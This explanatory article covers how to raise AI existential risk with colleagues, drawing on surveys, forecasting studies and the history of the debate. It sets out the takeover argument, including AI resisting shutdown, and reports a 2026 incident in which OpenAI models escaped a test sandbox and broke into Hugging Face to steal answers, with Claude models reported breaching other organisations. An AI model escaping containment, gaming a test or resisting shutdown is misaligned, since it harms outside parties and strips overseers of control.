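# Raising AI risk with colleagues: what persuades, what damages relationships and what wins allies

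## What raising AI risk with colleagues involves

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The idea began as speculation by a few mathematicians and futurists, and people now argue about it at work. An engineer at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) may want a team to slow a project down. A lecturer may want the department to take on students who study the problem, and an office worker may only want a colleague at lunch to take the risk seriously.

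The person who raises AI risk may be mistaken, and so may the colleague who dismisses it. Expert opinion does not settle who is right. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for research on the neural networks behind today's systems. Yet they disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were the least concerned, though this may be because worried people read more about it.

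### The claim and the replies to it

The advocate usually says that AI which outperforms people may act against their interests and be hard to stop. Swoboda and colleagues break the reasoning into steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system can follow its instructions and still cause something nobody intended, much as King Midas got his golden touch and could no longer eat. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gathers resources, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. AI that improves AI could then quickly surpass human ability. When people notice that the system's goal differs from what they intended and try to shut it down or correct it, it has a reason to resist. If by then it plans and persuades far better than they do, they may never regain control.

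Researchers in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, try to prevent the first step in this chain. A colleague can also accept most of the steps but doubt one, such as the leap to rapid self-improvement. Advocates also mean different things by AI risk, so a sceptic can fairly ask which risk they mean. Some mean people using AI to build a biological weapon, which would not require a superhuman machine. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety specialists, found more dissent than its author expected from the standard view that AI takeover is the main threat.

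Some sceptics see no way for AI to cause human extinction. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, took that position in *Existential Risk?*, a public letter of June 2023, while granting that AI brings bias, job losses and concentrated power. An older objection was that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, used to think so too. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him in 2023 to estimate, with 90% confidence, that it was 5 to 20 years away. The older objection has become less convincing. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma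 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Advocates still have to answer Ng's request for a mechanism, which does not depend on the timetable.

LeCun objected, at a symposium described in *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), that he could think of no reason to build a survival instinct into a machine. Advocates answer with instrumental convergence, the argument that nobody has to build the instinct in if staying switched on helps with nearly every task. That answer assumes a system that single-mindedly maximises some goal. Humans do not obviously behave that way, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) leaves open whether generally intelligent AI would have to.

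Other critics, among them the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this. They note that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk. Their evidence also concerns public debate and legislation, and the objection has more force inside a workplace. Public attention can grow, but a team has limited hours, and time spent on speculative dangers leaves less for problems such as a biased hiring tool.

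A related argument is that the danger comes from human carelessness and malice, so fixing those would be enough. But somebody has to study the worst cases to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most. Another argument is that people will have plenty of chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice and switch the machines off. Swoboda and colleagues think the off switch is a poor safeguard against something that outwits its operators, but they take the earlier chances to stop more seriously. The main question is whether anyone would use those chances, since each lab fears that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead.

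Cynics also say that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors incumbents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this charge and rejects it. The charge applies far more to a chief executive with shares to sell than to a clerk at a shipping firm, and in either case people can't judge whether the warning is true from the speaker's motive.

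### From the fringe to the office

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the outcome might be the "physical extinction of the human race". Burden et al. recount that the cosmologist Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe", and they consider that scepticism reasonable given how speculative the ideas were then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought a more systematic version of these ideas to many readers.

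AI risk carried a stigma among AI researchers. David Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, entered the field after following Hinton's online lectures in 2012, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry. He told Canadian MPs that he found almost nobody thinking about the risk. He said extinction was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. Krueger is one witness, and an advocate, but Conn also reports that few AI researchers were worried at the start of 2015.

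The Future of Life Institute tried to change that by gathering leading AI researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, together with economists, lawyers and people who had long worried about AI, such as Bostrom. The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the programme covered jobs and economics before the "intelligence explosion", and left more than two hours on each full day for conversation on the beach.

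An open letter followed, which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January. More than 70 researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asks for research on how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and never mentions extinction. The wording is mild enough that a sceptic could sign it without conceding anything. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, as did Rees and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

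Conn, writing for the institute that had organised the conference, judged that by that December many researchers still were not worried, but most agreed that safety deserved thought sooner rather than later. Surveys of machine-learning researchers support this. In 2016, 47% wanted the field to give safety more priority, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% did in a later survey. The two surveys may have defined safety differently, though, and the later one defined it broadly enough to include ordinary reliability.

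The next public statement was blunter. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a single 22-word sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Meta's leaders did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry figures who had voiced their fears only in private. Hendrycks had kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign.

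The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant, according to its preamble, to create common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Employees at those three companies could now mention extinction in a meeting and cite their chief executive.

Since July 2026, people raising AI risk with colleagues have had a real incident to cite. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and with some safeguards deliberately lowered. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible, and in August it called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident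 and the road ahead* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April.

Advocates can fairly say that the incident illustrates the first step of their argument, since the models pursued a test score by a route no human had directed. The incident is much weaker evidence for the later steps. The models were working to get answers, not to survive, the damage appears to have been limited, and staff stopped them, as people who trust checkpoints would expect. However, the models had been loose for days before OpenAI noticed.

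Talk inside the industry changed quickly afterwards. More than a thousand lab employees signed a petition that month calling for frontier AI development to be deliberately paced. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026). View counts are weak evidence of how many readers agreed.

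### Three workplaces

People at a frontier lab already know what the subject is. TIME reported in 2023 that about 600 people, a quarter of Google DeepMind's staff, belonged to an internal group that discussed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), although being interested in the topic doesn't mean fearing it. The conversation is difficult because speaker and listener both earn their living from the technology. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Fortune (2026) reported that he also urged lab researchers to follow him, so a listener who agrees may then have to consider whether to stay in the job. But lab staff are also close to the important decisions, and can tighten a test or argue for holding a model back.

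University researchers have more freedom to change direction, but they can lose their reputation, their funding and a sense of what their career was for. A doctoral student who raises extinction risk depends on senior researchers for references. Those senior researchers may have decades of work to reconsider. Bengio describes this as painful, because accepting the argument meant questioning the value of his own research and his picture of himself as someone who does good. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons for dismissing the danger, includes the worry that discussing it in public could cost the field its funding and bring in regulators.

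Colleagues at an ordinary firm that uses AI have built nothing dangerous, so they have less cause to feel accused, but they also can't affect how fast OpenAI trains its next model. The speaker mostly risks losing credibility, by seeming odd or by taking up a meeting with something the company cannot influence. There is little evidence on this setting. The Center for AI Safety reports that a June 2026 survey found 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, which suggests that an advocate in an insurance office might get a friendlier hearing than expected. But people can be uneasy about the pace because they fear for their jobs, without being worried about extinction. The firm can make modest decisions about which AI tools to buy and which of its systems those tools may access. These decisions are more relevant to the larger debate than they look, given that Hugging Face was an outside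 company affected by somebody else's test.

### Four aims

"Convincing my colleagues" can mean changing their beliefs, gaining them as allies, changing a decision, or having the conversation without damaging the relationship. People confuse these goals, but they can achieve one without making progress on the others.

A colleague can believe the argument about AI risk without deciding to act on it. Bengio read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on losing control of AI, before it was published. He writes that he understood the argument "intellectually" but continued the same research for years and felt good about it. Watching ChatGPT work finally changed his mind. This is one man's recollection, and he now hopes others will make the same change, but it should worry any advocate who counts agreement as success.

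People can also change their decisions without changing their beliefs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed some training runs and further restricted its test environments. A manager could approve all of those measures to protect customers and company networks while thinking the extinction argument is nonsense.

Colleagues can also be allies without being persuaded about AI risk. LeCun signed the January 2015 letter, but on a panel that December he doubted that machines would ever have the drives that make people harm each other. Ng, on the same panel, said he was glad others were studying the ethics of AI but didn't want to spend his own time on it. Someone raising money for safety research could have used both men's goodwill, but would have been wrong to take LeCun's signature as agreement about extinction.

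Ng's 2023 letter *Existential Risk?* shows a relationship surviving a flat disagreement. He could not see how AI would wipe anyone out, and he compared the fears to old panics about novels and elevators. But he also wrote that he really respected Hinton and Bengio and felt obliged to keep an open mind. He was arranging to talk to people who took the danger seriously, and he asked readers to suggest others.

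## Finding out what colleagues already believe

People dismiss AI risk for different reasons. One engineer may think software will never have aims of its own, while another thinks it might, but not during their career. A third may accept the whole argument but keep building because they think a rival would build it anyway. An advocate who doesn't know which view a colleague holds can easily spend the conversation defending a point that colleague already accepts.

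When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune. He said Anthropic's staff think no rival would act as responsibly as they do. Coxon was leaving in protest, so he is not a neutral witness. But if he is right, explaining the danger to Anthropic's staff would only tell them what they already believe, and discussing whether racing makes anyone safer would be more useful.

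The simplest way to learn a colleague's view is to ask, starting with an open question such as what worries them most about AI. The answer shows whether they think of loss of control without prompting. Narrower questions can follow, like whether people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, or whether future systems will have goals of their own. An advocate who starts with extinction reveals their own view first, and a polite colleague may simply go along with it.

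### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 experts by Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge. The experts responded to nine statements about AI risk, which Field based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from Field's own fellowship programme.

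The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn a system off. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People in the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

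The table below gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each of seven of the statements, then each profession's average response on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
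| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
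| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last percentage is 78% in Field's abstract and 77% in the detailed results, which the table follows.

The averages by profession are based on very few people. Those for safety researchers are all multiples of 1/7 and those for industry are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that about seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. One engineer switching from 1 to 5 would raise the industry average by almost 0.3, so the differences between academics and industry mean little. But safety researchers disagree with both groups by much wider margins on whether the risks are overstated.

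The two clusters also overlap more than their names suggest. Since 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Such a colleague thinks the risks are exaggerated but still worth working on. An advocate who hears only that the risks are exaggerated could mistake a likely ally for an opponent.

Field also asked how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The detailed answers show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, which the abstract misreports as only 21% having "heard of" it.) The least concerned people knew the fewest of these concepts. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving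 AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It also doesn't establish that teaching the concepts would make people worry, though Field leans toward that conclusion. Worried people may read more, and safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their jobs, could produce part of the correlation on their own.

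Field also found that the most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. These correlations don't show that studying machine learning would make people worry less about AI, or that learning about the risk would make them worry more. When Field gave participants something to read about the risk, their views barely changed.

### Larger surveys of researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked people who had published AI papers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, and they believe the survey is the largest of its kind. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common. Another 5.1% were most worried about hype, so an advocate may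 well meet a researcher who worries more about talk of extinction than about the risk itself.

The 3.4% figure makes researchers look less worried about losing control than they are. The team counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, at 4.0%, and Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3.4% "doesn't tell the full story". Together the two categories reach at most 7.4%, about the same as the share for jobs. These figures also leave out anyone who takes the danger seriously but ranks another concern first.

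The older survey that advocates usually cite asked a different question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, or 10% for one wording of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The two surveys' results don't contradict each other, because a researcher could give that answer and still tell O'Donovan's team that misinformation was the main worry.

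Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, objecting that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that it used four wordings and got similar answers. That is a good reply to the charge that one question was badly phrased, but Dietterich objected to raising extinction at all, and all four wordings did that. O'Donovan and colleagues make much the same criticism, though they have a position of their own, since they call existential risk speculative and want policymakers to concentrate on harms the public already cares about.

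A colleague who is enthusiastic about AI may also worry about its risks. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But the same paper summarises a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. A colleague who is excited about the next model may therefore be easier to talk to about its dangers than one who thinks AI is a fad.

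These results are also ageing. O'Donovan's team collected its answers in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher can want that without expecting extinction, but an advocate who assumes that only 3% of colleagues are sympathetic is probably relying on outdated information.

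Low response rates make all these figures uncertain. About 5% of the people O'Donovan's team invited finished the survey, and nobody knows whether the other 95% share their views. Someone with a dozen colleagues can ask most of them.

### Colleagues outside the field

The public is gloomier about AI than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, so a colleague in an insurance office who says they are worried about AI may be thinking of a chatbot that won't put callers through to a person.

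In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence when a student association polled them in 2024. The year between the polls may explain some of the gap. Even so, the national figure would have been a poor guide to these students' views, and an office can differ from the country just as much.

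### Why colleagues stay quiet

What colleagues say in meetings can also mislead, because people often keep their worries to themselves. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks most others don't. Suppose twelve people in a team of twenty are uneasy about AI. Each waits for somebody else to mention it, hears nothing and concludes that the others are relaxed. Speaking up then seems to mean contradicting everyone else, so each stays quiet, and the other eleven take that silence as further evidence that nobody else is worried.

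In *Climate of silence* (2016), the psychologists Geiger and Swim studied this process among Pennsylvania State University students, using climate change as the topic. In one pilot survey, 87% of students were at least "cautious" about climate change, but in a second, only 30% thought that most students were concerned. Part of the gap comes from the labels, because only 47% of the first group counted as "concerned" or "alarmed". Students who doubted that most students were concerned were therefore not plainly wrong.

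Geiger and Swim then asked 305 students who did not doubt climate change to imagine working on a group project in the library when, after a few hours, the talk drifts to the weather. The students rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who thought most of their peers were concerned averaged −0.23, and those who thought most were doubtful averaged −0.85, so both groups were reluctant, but the second clearly more so. Their beliefs about the American public made no difference, which suggests that quoting a national poll at work won't do much to get quiet colleagues talking.

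The students in Geiger and Swim's study who expected disagreement stayed quiet because they feared looking incompetent, not because they feared being disliked. AI is at least as technical as climate science, so an office worker may well stay quiet around an engineer for the same reason. A clear explanation might help that person more than reassurance that disagreement won't harm friendships. Geiger and Swim caution, however, that the students didn't expect to deal with the same audience again. Colleagues do, so they may worry more about being liked.

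A second study tested whether beliefs about what other people think cause the silence. Groups of students in a classroom gave their opinions with electronic clickers. The experimenter then showed a fake graph of the results, with most of the class either concerned or unconcerned, and announced a discussion. Concerned students were more willing to take part when they believed the class agreed with them. Doubters were less willing when they believed the class was concerned, and the effect on them was about as large.

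Every student saw one of the two graphs, so we can't tell how much the friendly graph encouraged people and how much the unfriendly one put them off. The experimenter also told some classes that concern was rising and others that it was falling, but this made no difference. People seem to care what those around them think now, and hearing that more people are coming to agree with them may not embolden them.

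An advocate should think carefully about doubters before showing a team that most of its members are worried about AI risk. Seeing this may encourage the majority but silence the few who are not worried, and one of them may have the best objection.

There is some evidence of silence in the AI industry. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported a study in which AI workers kept their safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations, much as the students feared looking incompetent. But workers who judge their colleagues correctly can be afraid too, so silence alone doesn't prove pluralistic ignorance. Proving it requires comparing what people think with what they believe others think.

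For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their own views and for a guess at how many of their peers agreed. Some guesses were far off, which can happen when a few people repeat an opinion so loudly that it seems like the consensus. Only 17% believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%.

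The researchers judged one another's views on AGI fairly well. About 58% thought it should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents knew the subject was divisive, so an advocate shouldn't assume a silent majority exists. The survey reached about 5% of active researchers in the field, overrepresented Americans and probably Twitter users, and took place months before ChatGPT appeared. If someone feels sure of what their colleagues think, that may not mean they're right, since researchers who were completely confident in their guesses made larger errors, on average, than those who were only slightly confident.

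### A poll for a team of 20

A team can use the same method on itself. Each person says whether they agree with a few statements, then guesses how many of the 20 would agree. Michael and colleagues offered four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option, so that people had to say which way they leaned. People could also say that a question was badly posed or that they didn't know enough to answer. A team should keep those two options, since many colleagues will never have thought about the subject.

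Someone other than the advocate should run the poll, and a sceptic should check the wording. The organiser should promise in advance to publish every result, so that nobody can drop the ones they dislike.

Anonymity is difficult in a team of 20. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on employee protections in AI, designed an anonymous survey for staff at frontier labs in which every question is optional. AIWI advises respondents to use their own devices and stores any contact details separately from the answers. A team this small should also leave out job titles and comment boxes, because colleagues recognise each other's phrasing.

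Suppose 16 of the 20 respond, with the invented results below. The third column gives a range to allow for the four who did not. The lower figure assumes all four disagree with the statement, and the higher figure assumes all four agree.

| Statement | Agree, out of 16 | Possible total, out of 20 | Average guess, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could lose control of advanced AI in my lifetime | 10 | 10–14 | 6 |
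| I would welcome an hour's team discussion of this | 12 | 12–16 | 7 |
| We should stop using AI tools until the risk is clearer | 5 | 5–9 | 6 |

At least ten people think a loss of control is possible, although the average guess was 6, and the missing answers can't close that gap. The organiser should then separate the guesses of those who agreed from those of the people who didn't. If the ten who agreed guessed 5.4 on average and the other six guessed 7, the overall average is still 6, but the people who hold the view are the ones who most underestimate how many share it, which is pluralistic ignorance.

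Small gaps deserve less attention. Michael and colleagues point out that people who are unsure may guess near half, so an average guess of 10 when 13 agree might only reflect uncertainty. The first two rows are more convincing because the guesses fall well below half and the true totals are at least half.

In the third row, the average guess falls within the possible range, so there is no sign of hidden support for giving up AI tools, and a proposal to do so would probably fail. The discussion in the second row is a better thing to propose, since at least twelve people want it and most of them probably thought they were in a minority. Publishing the table would show all of them at once that others agree, as a petition does on a larger scale.

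If the first row had instead shown three people agreeing and an average guess of four, the team's silence would have accurately reflected its opinions, and the advocate would be starting in the minority.

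## Choosing which argument to make

Advocates disagree about whether to open with extinction or with something more familiar, and they have little evidence to settle it. Researchers have given experts short texts to read, had worried and sceptical people argue for weeks, and polled an audience before and after a talk. People who already knew the subject well changed their views little in any of these studies. Only one study found that newcomers changed their views more, and it had no comparison group.

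### What experts think of the reading

For the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their views on nine statements about AI before and after they read it. One text, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The third was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies. The fourth, a WIRED news story about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

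Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's readers responded much like those who read the news story. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 per text if the groups were of similar size. With so few readers, Field could have detected a large change of mind, but probably not a modest one. Each text also took less than five minutes to read. Forwarding an article is unlikely to convert an expert, but a longer course of reading might do more.

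Respondents rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, though the differences were again too small to be sure of. Some of their objections are more useful than the ratings. One reader objected to extrapolating from a graph, because extrapolating Moore's law the same way would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which known physics breaks down. Another saw no evidence in the text, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Both wanted a reason to think the trend would continue, which a more frightening story would not have given them.

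In a similar pilot study in 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked about 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at leading conferences, to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their clear favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher. Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about far more advanced systems. Their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. In their comments, they asked for more evidence and more AI researchers, and for less philosophy, fear and speculation.

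Gates and Burns didn't measure whether anyone's views changed. Everyone went through the same materials in a set order, so earlier items may have affected opinions of later ones. One of the items was a talk by Gates, which was rated well. The highest-rated items also put less emphasis on extinction than the two lowest-rated ones, and the researchers who rated them may have preferred them partly because there was less in them to accept. The ratings are still a reasonable guide to what a machine-learning colleague will finish reading.

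### Forecasters who argued for weeks

Months of argument should be a stronger test than a short text. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but neither changed the other's views much.

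*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a later project by several of the same researchers, in which people who disagreed worked together more closely to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

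At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried expert gave it 25%. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the worried experts' had fallen to 20%, though many participants said the discussions were not why they had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

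The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps, whereas the worried experts gave them more weight. To use invented numbers, suppose the case for catastrophe has five steps, all of which must hold. Someone who gives each step a 72.5% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 20% overall. Someone who gives each step 26% arrives at 0.12%. A less than threefold difference at each step thus produces a difference of about 170-fold in the conclusion.

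Suppose an advocate persuades the sceptic to raise the probability of one step from 26% to 100%. The sceptic's overall figure rises from 0.12% to only 0.46%. It makes more sense to ask about the step, because an advocate who asks for the overall figure would think the conversation had failed even though the sceptic had conceded a fifth of the case.

This arithmetic can also mislead a sceptic, because it covers only one path to disaster. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* starts with the familiar case, in which people build capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Someone who finds that case unlikely still has nine others to consider. But a colleague who hears several weak arguments may reasonably suspect that the advocate has nothing better.

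The two groups of forecasters agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. The median sceptic thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried expert said 88%. Asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried experts 40%. They disagreed about speed. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the worried experts in 2045. An advocate would therefore have had no need to persuade these sceptics that AI will be very capable.

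The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what would change people's minds by 2030. General progress in AI and its effect on the economy would do little. Among the findings most likely to change minds was one by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning whether AI could do this would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, averaged over the possible results. Still, the sceptics wanted demonstrations and were largely unmoved by theory.

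The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023. But OpenAI's models did not resist being shut down, so a forecaster who had asked for that could fairly say they still had not seen it.

Few colleagues resemble these 22 people. The organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried experts. People with firm views and professional pride in their forecasts may be among the hardest to persuade.

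### An evening at Harvard

The audience at a book talk had less at stake. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. His book with Eliezer Yudkowsky is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the audience knew what he would conclude.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues. One objection was that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

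Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The table groups them by how much they said they had known about the argument beforehand. Its head counts are calculated from the published percentages.

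| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Unchanged | Down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before and went up.

Luck is a poor explanation for the overall rise. Of the people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down, a split that would be very rare if both directions were equally likely. Kestin and Soares calculate that the result is 3,734 times more probable if people who change their minds go up at the observed rate than if they have an even chance of going up or down. This overstates the evidence a little, since they took the rate from the same data, but the margin is large.

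Self-selection is a bigger problem. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, 57% of them put the risk at 40% or more. (The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey said 5%, though that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded.) Before the talk, 93% also agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A sceptical team at work would be a very different audience. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if the talk annoyed some of them into leaving, their reaction is missing from the results.

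The audience may also have wanted to please the speaker. They answered the same questions again right after an hour-long talk by someone who plainly hoped they would give higher numbers. The survey was anonymous, which makes this less likely. But no comparison audience heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

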